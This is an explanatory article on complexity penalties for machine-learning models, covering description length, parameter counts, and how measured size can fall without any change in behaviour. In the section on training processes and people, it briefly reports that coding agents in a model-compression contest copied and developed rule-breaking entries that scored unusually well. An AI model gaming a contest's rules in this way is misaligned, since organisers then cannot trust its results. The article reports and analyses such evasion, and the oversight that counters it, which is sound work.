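# Complexity penalties on learned models: description length, parameter counts and whether they can be evaded

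## Penalties, codes and the difference between a model and its description

A complexity penalty worsens a machine-learning model's score in proportion to the model's size. Size may mean the number of adjustable values, the number of bits on a disk, or the length of the shortest program that produces the model (its Kolmogorov complexity). But size is a property of a description, and one behaviour has many descriptions. A trained network can encode the same calculation in few numbers or many, so its measured size may drop while it behaves exactly as before.

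### What a penalty is for

A learned model is a function with blanks in it. Its designers fix the form of a calculation that turns inputs into outputs, and leave some of the numbers open. Training fills in those numbers, the parameters or weights, by adjusting them again and again until the outputs match a set of examples. The loss measures how badly they still fail to match. With a penalty, training minimises a sum:

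loss + λ × complexity

The developer chooses λ, a positive number that sets how much accuracy is worth giving up for one unit of simplicity. The developer can also use the same sum after training to choose between finished models.

The oldest reason for wanting such a sum is overfitting. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this by fitting a curve to points. For any n points, there is a polynomial of degree n − 1 that passes exactly through all of them. Because it also fits the noise, it typically does very badly on a second sample from the same source, where a simpler curve that missed every point by a little would have done better. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen began to develop in 1978, is to choose the hypothesis that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the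 hypothesis itself and then the data with its help.

Limited storage is a more mundane reason for a penalty, since phones and embedded devices have little memory. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analyses a contest built around that constraint, which OpenAI ran in the spring of 2026. Entrants had to fit a language model's compressed weights and its training code into 16 megabytes. Such a cap is a penalty that is zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it. Some AI safety researchers hope that honest models are simpler than deceptive ones, so that a complexity penalty would favour the honest ones. Legislators use a model's size, or the computation used to train it, to decide whether legal duties apply to it.

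These purposes require measuring different things. Stored bits take up a phone's memory regardless of what they compute. Overfitting depends on how many alternatives the learner could choose from. A legislator mostly cares about what the model can do, and the number of bits is at best a proxy for that.

### Codes, probabilities and the scarcity of short descriptions

Penalizing a model in bits requires a code, which is a table that gives every possible message its own string of 0s and 1s. Grünwald compares two codes for the messages a, b and c. Both send a as 0 and b as 10, but the first sends c as 11 and the second sends it as 01. Either works for a single message. In a sequence of messages, the second is ambiguous, because 010 could mean a then b, or c then a. The first is a prefix code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so the reader can always tell where each one ends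 without separators.

Short codewords are scarce, and Kraft's inequality gives the exact terms. If the codewords of a prefix code have lengths L₁, L₂ and so on, then

2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + … ≤ 1

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a short proof of the Kraft inequality. Each codeword corresponds to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion starts with that codeword after the point. The codeword 0 covers 0 to ½, 10 covers ½ to ¾, and 11 covers ¾ to 1. A codeword of length L always covers an interval of width 2^(−L). Since no codeword begins another, the intervals don't overlap, so their widths add up to at most 1. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies this inequality, some prefix code has those lengths. The designer of a code therefore has a total width of 1 to divide among the codewords. A one-bit codeword takes up half of it, and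 a ten-bit codeword takes up less than a thousandth.

Probabilities also have to add up to 1, and they correspond to the lengths of codewords in a prefix code. For any set of probabilities, there is a prefix code that uses −log₂ p bits, rounded up to a whole number, for a message of probability p. A message with probability ½ takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Conversely, the codeword lengths L of any prefix code give weights 2^(−L) that can be treated as probabilities, though they may add up to less than 1. Choosing a code therefore amounts to assigning a probability to each message.

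The messages can also be models. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, define a complexity measure as any score on predictors that satisfies Kraft's inequality. Each model with a description of k bits or fewer contributes at least 2^(−k) to the Kraft sum, which cannot exceed 1, so at most 2^k models can have descriptions that short. Ten bits can therefore single out at most 1,024 models, whatever language the descriptions are written in.

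No code shortens every file. Grünwald calculates that any code fixed in advance shortens fewer than one in a million random bit strings by more than 20 bits. The same limit applies to files of weights. A compressor that works well on trained networks does so because its designer gave short codewords to patterns that trained networks tend to have, leaving longer ones for all other files.

The same scarcity is what guards against overfitting. When there are few short candidates, it is unlikely that a bad one among them fits a large number of examples by luck. Yang and colleagues give the standard result. Suppose the shortest model that agrees with all n training examples has a description of ℓ bits, and that the examples are independent draws from one source. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's error rate on new examples from that source is at most

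(ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a description of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ of 1%, the bound comes to about 0.7%.

A rule that predicts well on data from one source can fail on data from another. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues planted a false cue, an intermediate value that matched the final answer throughout training. A model that could see the whole written working got every answer right on new examples of the same kind. When the researchers broke the link between cue and answer, it got 7% right, and 92.7% of its answers repeated the cue. They attribute this to the rule "copy this value" being shorter than the rule for solving the problem, so a preference for short rules doesn't exclude it.

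*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that sender and receiver need to agree on a method before they communicate. Without that agreement, a description length has no meaning. Whatever they share at that point is side information, which the length does not include, and there can be a lot of it. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, describe a sender, Alice, who transmits a model and then a set of labels to a receiver, Bob. Bob already has all the corresponding inputs. He also knows the network's architecture and the probability that the code gives to each setting of the weights. The length of Alice's message therefore covers only the weights and whatever the model gets wrong. The probabilities for the weights can be chosen freely, and a different choice would give the same weights a different length.

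### One function, three sets of weights

A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show the gap between a function and its description:

f(x) = v · max(0, w · x)

The unit multiplies its input by w, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by v. With w = 1 and v = 1, it returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. With w = 10 and v = 0.1, it does the same, because the last step cancels the factor of ten introduced by the first. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that, for this kind of unit, you can multiply the incoming weights by any positive number and divide the outgoing weight by the same number without changing the function. A third version uses two copies of the unit side by side, each with w = 1 and v = 0.5, whose outputs add up to the original output.

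The three give the same output on every input, so they are functionally equivalent in the terminology of *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), but their scores may differ.

| Weights | Parameters | Sum of squared weights | Bits in a sample code |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1, v = 1 | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| w = 10, v = 0.1 | 2 | 100.01 | 88 |
| Two units, each with w = 1, v = 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 34 |

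The sum of squared weights is a common penalty. The last column applies the −log₂ p rule to an invented code. The sender and receiver agree on how many weights to expect, that the weights come in steps of 0.01, and that they follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Encoding a weight w then takes about 8 + 0.72w² bits.

The parameter count is the same for (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), while their sums of squares differ by a factor of fifty. The sum of squares penalizes the duplicate unit only slightly, and setting all four weights of the double version to about 0.71 removes even that penalty, since the function is unchanged and the sum returns to 2. The sum of squares leaves out the fixed 8 bits that each extra weight adds in the sample code, however small the weight.

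None of the figures in the table is a property of f. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes the general case by dividing all possible weight settings into classes, each containing many settings that compute the same function. One could define the complexity of f as the lowest figure in its class. That definition is clean, but the lowest figure is hard to find for a network of realistic size.

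### Three routes to a lower score

Evasion here means any drop in measured complexity, intended or not, without a matching change in what the model does or can do. It can happen in three ways.

The simplest way to lower a complexity penalty is to describe the same function in fewer bits. Going from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) saves 71 bits in the sample code, and merging the duplicate units saves 16. This is exactly what someone who wants to save storage is after. It is also fair when the penalty guards against overfitting, provided the code was fixed in advance, because the shorter description was always available and the longer one overstated the complexity. Shaw and colleagues note that neural networks often compress to far less than a naive count of their parameters would suggest. But if a limit uses size as a proxy for capability, a developer can meet it by shortening the description without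 reducing the model's abilities.

Content can also move into side information. Grünwald points out that once a string of data is known, one can always design a code that sends it as "1". Kraft's inequality allows this if the favoured model gets the codeword 1 and every other codeword gets a 0 in front, which makes it only one bit longer. A model that took a billion bits now takes one, but it is no simpler, because the receiver must already have a table containing the billion bits. The defence is to fix the code before anyone has seen the data or the trained model, and to define broadly what counts toward the length. The contest rules, for example, counted the training code as well as the weights toward the 16-megabyte cap. Under a cap on weights alone, an entrant could have typed part of the model into the program as constants.

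Finally, the scoring formula may not correspond to any code. Suppose a program forecasts the next letter of a text and gives four different letters a probability of ½ each. The formula −log₂ p assigns each letter one bit, but there are only two one-bit codewords. The Kraft sum is 2, above the limit of 1 for a decodable code, so the score is lower than the length of any file that a receiver could decode. Reading a bare parameter count as a number of bits creates a related problem. The small network can produce a line of any positive slope with two parameters, so infinitely many functions share the score 2, but the counting limit allows only finitely many. Rounding the weights to a grid and counting a stated number of bits for each fixes this.

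Entrants in the contest competed on bits per byte, which is the sum of −log₂ p over a text the model has not seen, divided by the text's length in bytes. In *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, the participant leon2k2k2k reported that a cluster of entries with apparent gains, including one of their own, relied on a scoring method whose probabilities do not form a valid distribution. This is a contestant's analysis, not a ruling by the organisers, but it is a reminder that an invalid score need not come from bad faith. The fault was in the part of the score that measures the data, so a check on the model's size would have missed it.

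### Training processes and people

Ordinary training changes only the weights. If the penalty is the sum of squares and the small network starts at (10, 0.1), training will drift towards (1, 1), because the loss stays the same as long as w times v equals 1, while the penalty falls from 100.01 to 2. It will stop slightly short, since making the slope a little too small also lowers the penalty. This happens without anyone intending it. Ordinary training cannot exploit side information, because it cannot rewrite the code table or move a file out of the counted folder. It can, however, exploit a faulty penalty formula wherever the fault depends on the weights.

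A person can take all three routes, because a person chooses the code, decides which files count and often writes the scoring script. Software can now do this on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that the vast majority of entrants mentioned using coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. When an entry that broke the rules scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied the idea and kept developing it. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 of 1,478 scored entries from their analysis because the scores were so low that they suspected the test text had leaked into the models.

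To stop a training process from evading a penalty, the developer can look for a better formula, such as one that gives functionally equivalent weights the same value. A better formula is not enough when people are trying to evade the penalty, because they can exploit whatever the formula doesn't cover, so somebody also has to check their entries. OpenAI independently reproduced every submission on its main leaderboard, and during the busiest weeks it needed its own AI system to flag entries for human review.

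## Counting parameters

The cheapest way to measure a model's complexity is to count its parameters. Statisticians have long done this with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978 for choosing between models of the same data. For a model with d parameters and n observations, the criterion is

−log p(data | best-fitting parameters) + (d/2) · log n

and the statistician picks the model with the lowest value. (Many textbooks double the whole expression, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

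With logarithms to base 2, this is a description length. The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the data once the receiver has the model, and the second is the number needed to encode the parameters, at ½ log₂ n bits each. Each parameter needs only that many bits because an estimate from n observations typically has an error proportional to 1/√n, so digits beyond that precision are noise. Picking out one of roughly √n distinguishable values takes log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits. With a million observations, that is about 10 bits per parameter.

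The formula is an approximation for large n, and it holds only for regular models. Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, give two conditions for regularity. Different parameter settings must give different predictions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the parameters, must have full rank. Full rank means that every small change in the parameters changes the model.

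Neural networks fail both conditions. The weights of the earlier one-unit network, v · max(0, w · x), can go from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) without changing any output. With 1,000 observations, the BIC penalty is about 10 bits for those two weights and about 20 bits for the equivalent version with a duplicate unit. Sun and Nielsen propose counting the rank of the Fisher matrix instead, which is 1 for both versions. They also point out that BIC would favour shallow networks over deep ones, even though deep networks generalise well.

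### One number can hold a whole dataset

BIC's penalty of ½ log₂ n bits per parameter assumes that nobody has hidden information in a parameter's later digits, but someone can do so if precision is unlimited.

Take five yes-or-no labels, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. Written after a binary point they become 0.10110, which is ½ + ⅛ + 1/16, or 0.6875. A model whose only parameter is a = 0.6875 can recover them by doubling the number, reading off the whole part as a label, keeping the fraction and repeating:

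| Fraction | Doubled | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6875 | 1.375 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A million labels would need a million binary digits, but the parameter count would still be one.

Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a family of models by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest N for which the family can label some set of N points in all 2^N possible ways, using a different parameter setting for each. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points can be split in all sixteen. A line also has three coefficients, so in this case the parameter count equals the VC dimension.

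The function sin(ax) has one parameter but an infinite VC dimension. A point is labeled 1 if the sine is negative and 0 if it is positive. With a = 2π × 0.703125, or about 4.418, the points x = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 get the labels 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. (The number 0.703125 is the earlier 0.6875 with an extra binary 1 at the end, which keeps the sine from being exactly zero at any of these points.) Each doubling of x shifts the binary digits one place, as in the table, so more digits can encode labels for any number of points. This doesn't work for every set of points, since no value of a makes the sine positive at 1, 2 and 4 but negative at 3. However, an infinite VC dimension only requires that for every N some suitable set of N points exists.

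Steven Piantadosi carried the idea over from labels to measurements in *One parameter is always enough* (2018), and Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, works through the construction in detail. The model is a smooth formula with one parameter α:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α), for x = 0, 1, 2, …

Here τ is the number of bits stored per data point. Raising x by one multiplies the angle by 2^τ, which shifts its binary digits τ places to the left. Since sin² is periodic, the digits that have moved past the binary point no longer matter, and the next τ digits determine the output. Boué chose values of α that made the formula produce drawings of animals, a recording of a voice saying "Hello world" and small colour images of 3,072 values each.

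The digits of α contain all the information. A thousand data points at 8 bits each take 8,000 bits, or about 2,400 decimal digits. Boué also encoded 95 daily prices of the S&P 500 share index in about 230 decimal digits. The formula reproduced those prices with one parameter but had learned nothing from them, and the values it gave for the following days were random.

### Fixed networks that approximate everything

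Yarotsky (2021), in *Elementary superexpressive activations*, proved a similar result for networks of fixed size. An activation function is the fixed nonlinear step that each unit applies, such as max(0, ·) in the one-unit network. If the units use sine and arcsine, one architecture can approximate every continuous function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, to any accuracy by changing only the weights. The number of units grows in proportion to d² and doesn't depend on the target function or the accuracy.

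The proof is easiest to follow in his variant that uses rounding. The network divides the input range into N cells, small enough that the target function hardly varies within any of them, and rounds each input to the number of its cell. It then passes the cell numbers through a curve that turns them into N values for which no combination with rational coefficients adds up to zero unless all the coefficients are zero. Finally, it multiplies each value by the same weight s and keeps only the fractional part. For any N target heights, some s brings all N fractional parts as close to their targets as you like. A more accurate approximation needs more cells and a new s, but no more units.

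Later work gives explicit sizes. According to *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (2026), a 2022 construction with a different activation function needs a width of 36d(2d + 1) and a depth of 11 for a function of d inputs, which is 108 units per layer when d = 1. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) extends the guarantee from a function's values to its slopes.

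Yarotsky also proved that no fixed architecture can approximate every continuous function to any accuracy if its units use max(0, ·), tanh, the sigmoid or other common activation functions without a periodic part, as most practical networks do. The output of such a network can cross zero only a limited number of times, whatever its weights, so it cannot match a target that oscillates fast enough to cross more often. One later construction uses a fixed network of max(0, ·) units, but *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* notes that the user has to supply an encoding of the target function as side information in the input.

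All of these constructions need something that hardware doesn't have:

- **The binary labels** need one digit of a per label. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so it runs out after 53 labels.
- **The sine classifier** needs the same digits, plus exact arithmetic on huge inputs. With the points above, the thousandth is 2^999.
- **Boué's formula** needs τ digits per data point. At 8 bits each, a 64-bit number has room for six. He used a software library for arbitrary-precision arithmetic.
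- **Yarotsky's networks** need unlimited precision in the weights and a way to find s. He calls the search in his proof practically unfeasible even for fairly small N.

Ordinary training is unlikely to find such an s either, because a minute change in it scrambles the outputs.

### Bits per parameter

Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of bits each one may use fixes this problem. A network with P weights of b bits each can hold at most Pb bits about the training data. Under this rule, the one-parameter model of five labels counts as five bits, exactly as many as it takes to store the labels themselves.

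Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much of that ceiling trained networks use. They generated up to 20 million fictional people, each with a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained language models on short biographies of them. Because the facts were random, none could be inferred from the others, and each person's facts contained a known amount of information, about 47.6 bits excluding the name. Allen-Zhu and Li converted each model's loss on the names and facts into a lower bound on the number of bits it had stored.

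Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the figure was about 1. Width, depth and the choice among several common architectures made little difference after long training. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The stored facts were also usable. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people described in the training data, the models could answer questions about most of the others.

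Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings. Each string had 64 symbols drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per symbol and 704 bits per string. They measured memorisation as the total information in the dataset minus the number of bits needed to encode it with the trained model's help. As the datasets grew, this figure rose and then levelled off at an average of 3.5 bits per parameter for weights stored in 16 bits. Storing the weights in 32 bits raised the average only to 3.8, so most of the extra bits held no data. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the best possible weights.

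| Experiment | Material | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Invented biographies | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Invented biographies | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, rounded to 4 bits | Invented biographies | 0.7 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit weights | Random strings | 3.5 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit weights | Random strings | 3.8 |

The number of bits stored per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and got only about 0.78 bits per parameter for its family of small models. A roughly linear relationship between parameter count and stored bits recurs within individual model families. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this relationship in reverse, estimating a closed model's undisclosed parameter count from the facts the model can reproduce.

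Storage capacity limits how far a developer can evade a parameter count. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. To store 14 billion bits of random facts in 8-bit weights, a developer would need at least 1.75 billion parameters. That would reduce the reported count by a factor of four, and nothing in these experiments comes near that. Wider weights would allow a larger reduction, but a rule that counts bits would include the extra width.

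But the floor applies only to content that can't be compressed. A model that has learned to multiply doesn't have to store the products. The capacity results don't rule out a small model becoming much better at reasoning by running a short procedure many times.

### Which parameters count

An ordinary language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. A looped model runs the same stack several times, feeding the output of each pass into the next, which adds computation without adding parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that make four passes. On most benchmarks, they matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In controlled experiments, looping did not change how much the models stored, about 2 bits per parameter, but it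 greatly improved performance on tasks that required combining facts.

*CHASE* (2026) isolates the effect on an artificial arithmetic task. At the hardest setting, a model with four layers got 37.45% of the answers right with a single pass and 99.35% with six passes through the same four layers. Among models that all applied 24 layers in total, those with fewer distinct layers and more passes did better.

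Very small models have used the same approach on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. In 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 40.3% with 27 million parameters, more than many commercial language models at the time. Its two networks took turns updating its working state. The Tiny Recursive Model replaced them with a single shared network, and *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that it scored 44.6% with 5 to 7 million parameters. But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, lists a score of only 8% for it on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

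A shared layer should count once, rather than once per pass, when the parameter count is meant to measure storage, since "repeat these four layers six times" describes the 24-layer calculation completely and much more briefly. When the count is a proxy for capability or for the compute needed to run the model, counting the layer once gives too low a figure. A developer facing a cap on parameters could therefore share weights and reduce the count by much more than the model's ability.

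Developers can quote either the total number of parameters in a mixture-of-experts model or the active number, meaning those used for any one token (a word or piece of a word). The two differ because each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only one or a few of them. In one design that Allen-Zhu and Li tested, each layer has 32 experts. A layer of width d has 68d² parameters, of which 6d² are active, so the total is about 11 times the active number.

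The amount of knowledge the model stored tracked its total parameter count. Counting all its parameters, it stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than an ordinary model after 1,000 exposures. Dividing by the active parameters instead would give about 17 bits per parameter, more than a 16-bit weight can hold. The active count is a reasonable guide to the computation per token, but it can greatly underestimate how much knowledge a model stores. A law that uses the term "parameters" without defining it leaves open which count applies.

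Lookup tables add another ambiguity. Every language model has at least one, the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, normally has 124 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li counted 88 million, over a quarter fewer, because they left out the rows for unused tokens. This was sensible for their purpose, since the biographies in their data used only 3,275 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens.

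A developer could go further and move a table out of the network into a separate file that the program reads as it runs, making the table side information. Allen-Zhu and Li note that a model could even have a fixed dataset written into its architecture and reproduce it with no trainable parameters. Their lower bound on the number of bits a model needs therefore applies to datasets drawn at random, not to any single dataset known in advance.

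## Measuring a trained network in bits

The number of weights times the bits in each is only an upper limit on the information a network holds. Finding how many bits a particular network needs requires choosing a code and measuring the length of the encoded network.

Most of this work uses the earlier set-up in which Alice sends labels to Bob, who already has the inputs, say 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. A trained network predicts most of the labels and so shortens the message, but Bob doesn't have the network. The codes differ mainly in how Alice gets the network to Bob.

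### Sending the weights first

In a two-part code, Alice trains a network on all the data, sends Bob its weights, and then sends the labels with the network's help. The total is

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits for the model M, and L(D | M) is the number for the data D once Bob has the model. By the −log₂ p rule, a label to which the network gave a probability of 99% costs 0.014 bits, and one at 1% costs 6.6. Summed over the training set, this is the ordinary classification loss, so anyone who trains a classifier in the usual way is already minimising L(D | M) and ignoring L(M).

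Without a model, encoding a ten-class label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) gives totals of 199 kilobits for the labels of MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and 166 kilobits for those of CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs). A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32,000 kilobits, about 200 times as many as the CIFAR-10 labels take without a network.

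The weights can be encoded in fewer bits. To fit networks on phones, engineers delete connections and round the remaining weights, but the published examples that Blier and Ollivier collected still needed more than 400 kilobits for MNIST and 14,000 kilobits for CIFAR-10. Another method trains only k numbers, each of which moves all the weights in a fixed random direction. Bob can regenerate the starting point and the directions from a shared random seed, so Alice sends only the k numbers. On MNIST, 290 of them were enough for 90% accuracy, which comes to 9,280 bits at 32 bits each. That total excludes the bits needed to send the labels, which are substantial when one prediction in ten is wrong.

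### Noisy weights

In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp proposed a code that doesn't fix the precision of the weights in advance. They observed that the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights already amounts to a two-part code that encodes the weights using a bell curve and a fixed grid, like the sample code for the one-unit network. They objected that the grid gives every weight the same precision. Some weights can be well off without affecting the predictions, and sending those precisely is "a terrible waste of bits".

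They replaced each weight with a bell curve Q, whose centre and width both change during training. A wide curve means that the exact value hardly matters. Alice and Bob also agree beforehand on a bell curve P, the prior. The cost of the weight is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, which is the average of log₂(Q(w)/P(w)) over values w drawn from Q. If P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cost in bits is

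log₂(1/σ) + (σ² + μ² − 1) / (2 ln 2)

A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.01 takes 6.6 bits to describe. If the standard deviation can grow to 0.5, it takes only 1.2 bits. A weight for which Q is the same as P takes zero bits, because training has put no information into it.

It isn't obvious how Alice could send a weight for 1.2 bits. Hinton and van Camp explain it with what they call the "bits back" argument:

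1. Alice draws an exact value from Q, on a grid with steps of 0.01. To make the draw she uses up about 7.7 random bits.
2. She sends that value with the code based on P, which takes about 8.9 bits.
3. She sends the labels, using the network with the exact values she drew.
4. Bob decodes the labels. He now has all of Alice's data, so he runs the same training and obtains Q. From Q and the exact value, he can work out which random bits Alice used.

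Those 7.7 bits could have been part of another file that Alice wanted to send. Bob receives them without Alice sending any extra bits, so the net description length of the weight is 8.9 − 7.7 = 1.2 bits. A grid ten times finer would add 3.3 bits to both figures and leave the difference unchanged.

Adding noise to the weights reduces the bits needed to encode them, but it makes the predictions worse, so the labels need more bits. Training minimises the sum. As *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) notes, the negative of this sum is the evidence lower bound, the standard objective in a statistical technique called variational inference. This is why people call it the variational code, and why any variational method can also estimate code length. The code favours regions of weight space where the loss is flat, and the local learning coefficient measures this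 flatness more exactly. The code length still depends on which weights are used to express a function. For the one-unit network, the weights (10, 0.1) still take far more bits than (1, 1) under this prior.

Hinton and van Camp tried the method on one small problem, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 numbers describing each. They had 105 training examples and a network with 521 weights. Without a penalty, the network's squared error on new molecules was 0.967 times that of always guessing the average. The noisy-weight penalty reduced this ratio to 0.286, and a carefully tuned sum-of-squares penalty reduced it to 0.317.

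The shortest description belonged to a useless network that ignored its input and always gave the average answer, not to the network that scored 0.286. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment". With only 105 examples, an informative network shortened the description of the answers by fewer bits than its weights added. They avoided the useless solution by multiplying the description length of the weights by 0.05 at the start of training and raising the factor to 1 in steps. The good result therefore depended on the optimiser getting stuck before it reached the minimum.

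### Sending nothing but labels

The prequential code avoids sending weights. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks and the same training program. Alice sends the first block of labels without using the network to encode them. Both then train on that block and get the same network, which Alice uses to encode the next block. They train again on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Alice has sent all the labels.

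Here is an example with invented numbers, for 1,000 labels in ten classes:

| Block | Labels | Bits per label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.32 | 332 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.5 | 150 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.4 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 922 |

Without a network, sending the same labels would take about 3,322 bits. After Bob decodes the last block, he can train on all 1,000 labels and get exactly the network Alice has, although she never sent him any weights.

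This message is shorter when the network learns quickly from few examples. Memorising earlier labels doesn't shorten it, because the network has never seen the block it is helping to encode. Rescaling the finished weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) doesn't change the length either, since the weights aren't in the message. But the length depends on the training run, so you can't compute it from a downloaded model without the training data and the training program.

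### The 2018 comparison

Blier and Ollivier compared these codes on the two image collections. The lengths below are in kilobits.

| Code | MNIST length | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 length | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
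| Two-part, random directions | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 or 24.1 | 98.2% or 95.5% | 89.0 | 66.5% or 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The two-part figures cover only the weights, so the full messages would be longer. The paper gives two sets of values for the variational code.

The prequential code was by far the shortest, at 0.07 bits per label on MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10. For regular models, under strong assumptions, the lengths of two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all equal the unavoidable uncertainty in the labels plus the BIC penalty, apart from a constant. Neural networks don't usually meet those assumptions, so their code lengths can differ more.

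The variational code did surprisingly badly, since its training minimises the length it reports. Blier and Ollivier left the reason open. The optimiser may have failed to find the shortest code, or independent bell curves may be too crude to describe which weights fit the data. They doubted that the prior was to blame, because several others gave similar results. The variational code compressed best with small networks that classified poorly, so a developer who used it to choose a model would have chosen a bad one.

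The variational objective did pass one useful test. A large network can fit random labels perfectly, which seems to count against any link between fitting and learning. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network with this objective on MNIST images with random labels, the message was as long as it would have been without a network, and the weights contained no information. With the true labels, the message was much shorter, and about half of it described the weights.

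The prequential code is inefficient at the start of the message because a large network trained on a few hundred examples can assign high probability to wrong labels, which takes more bits than using no network. On CIFAR-10, the best network encoded new labels in fewer bits than plain transmission after about 1,000 examples, but needed 5,000 to offset the extra bits it had used earlier. If Alice instead names the best of several networks for each block, which adds almost nothing to the message, the total falls from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits. The same architecture also gave a shorter code when training included randomly altered copies of the pictures and a standard technique for stabilising the layers.

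### How much of the message is the model?

At the end of the prequential example, Bob has both the labels and a trained network, for 922 bits. Suppose that the final network, which has trained on all 1,000 labels, needs only 50 bits to encode them. The difference is the prequential regret:

922 − 50 = 872 bits

All 872 bits encode labels, so this number is not the size of the model. Blier and Ollivier interpreted it as the information that the trained weights contain about the data, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which that interpretation is correct.

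One way to measure a trained network's weights in bits is to build a code from the training procedure. If we kept the inputs, drew new labels for them from the true distribution, and trained again many times, T(θ) would be the share of runs that ended with the weights θ. The code gives θ a codeword of −log₂ T(θ) bits, so weights that training often produces get short codewords.

The proof is short when training is deterministic. Let P(y) be the true probability of the training labels y, F(y) the probability that the final network gives them, and S(y) the probability that the prequential scheme gives them as a whole. The regret is then log₂ F(y) − log₂ S(y). The theorem assumes that F(y) is at least T(y | θ), the probability that the labels were y given that training ended at θ. By Bayes' rule, T(y | θ) = P(y)/T(θ), and substituting this gives

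regret ≥ −log₂ T(θ) + [log₂ P(y) − log₂ S(y)]

The bracketed term is never negative on average, because no code is shorter on average than the one based on the true probabilities. The average regret is therefore at least the average description length of the weights. If training involves random choices, the same argument holds after subtracting the bits recovered by bits-back coding from the description length.

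The result depends on the assumption about F(y). In the example, the final network gives the labels a probability of 2^(−50), so the assumption requires the weights to leave at least 50 bits of uncertainty about which labels produced them, as they would if 2^50 equally likely sets of labels all led to the same weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues consider this typical of networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. They say that the assumption fails when a network underfits, or when it memorises so strongly that the weights identify the labels, and that nobody can check it directly for a real network. The assumption could also fail in deterministic training with 32-bit weights, where changing one label changes the updates and usually the last digits of many weights. The exact weights could then identify the labels even if the network had memorised nothing of interest.

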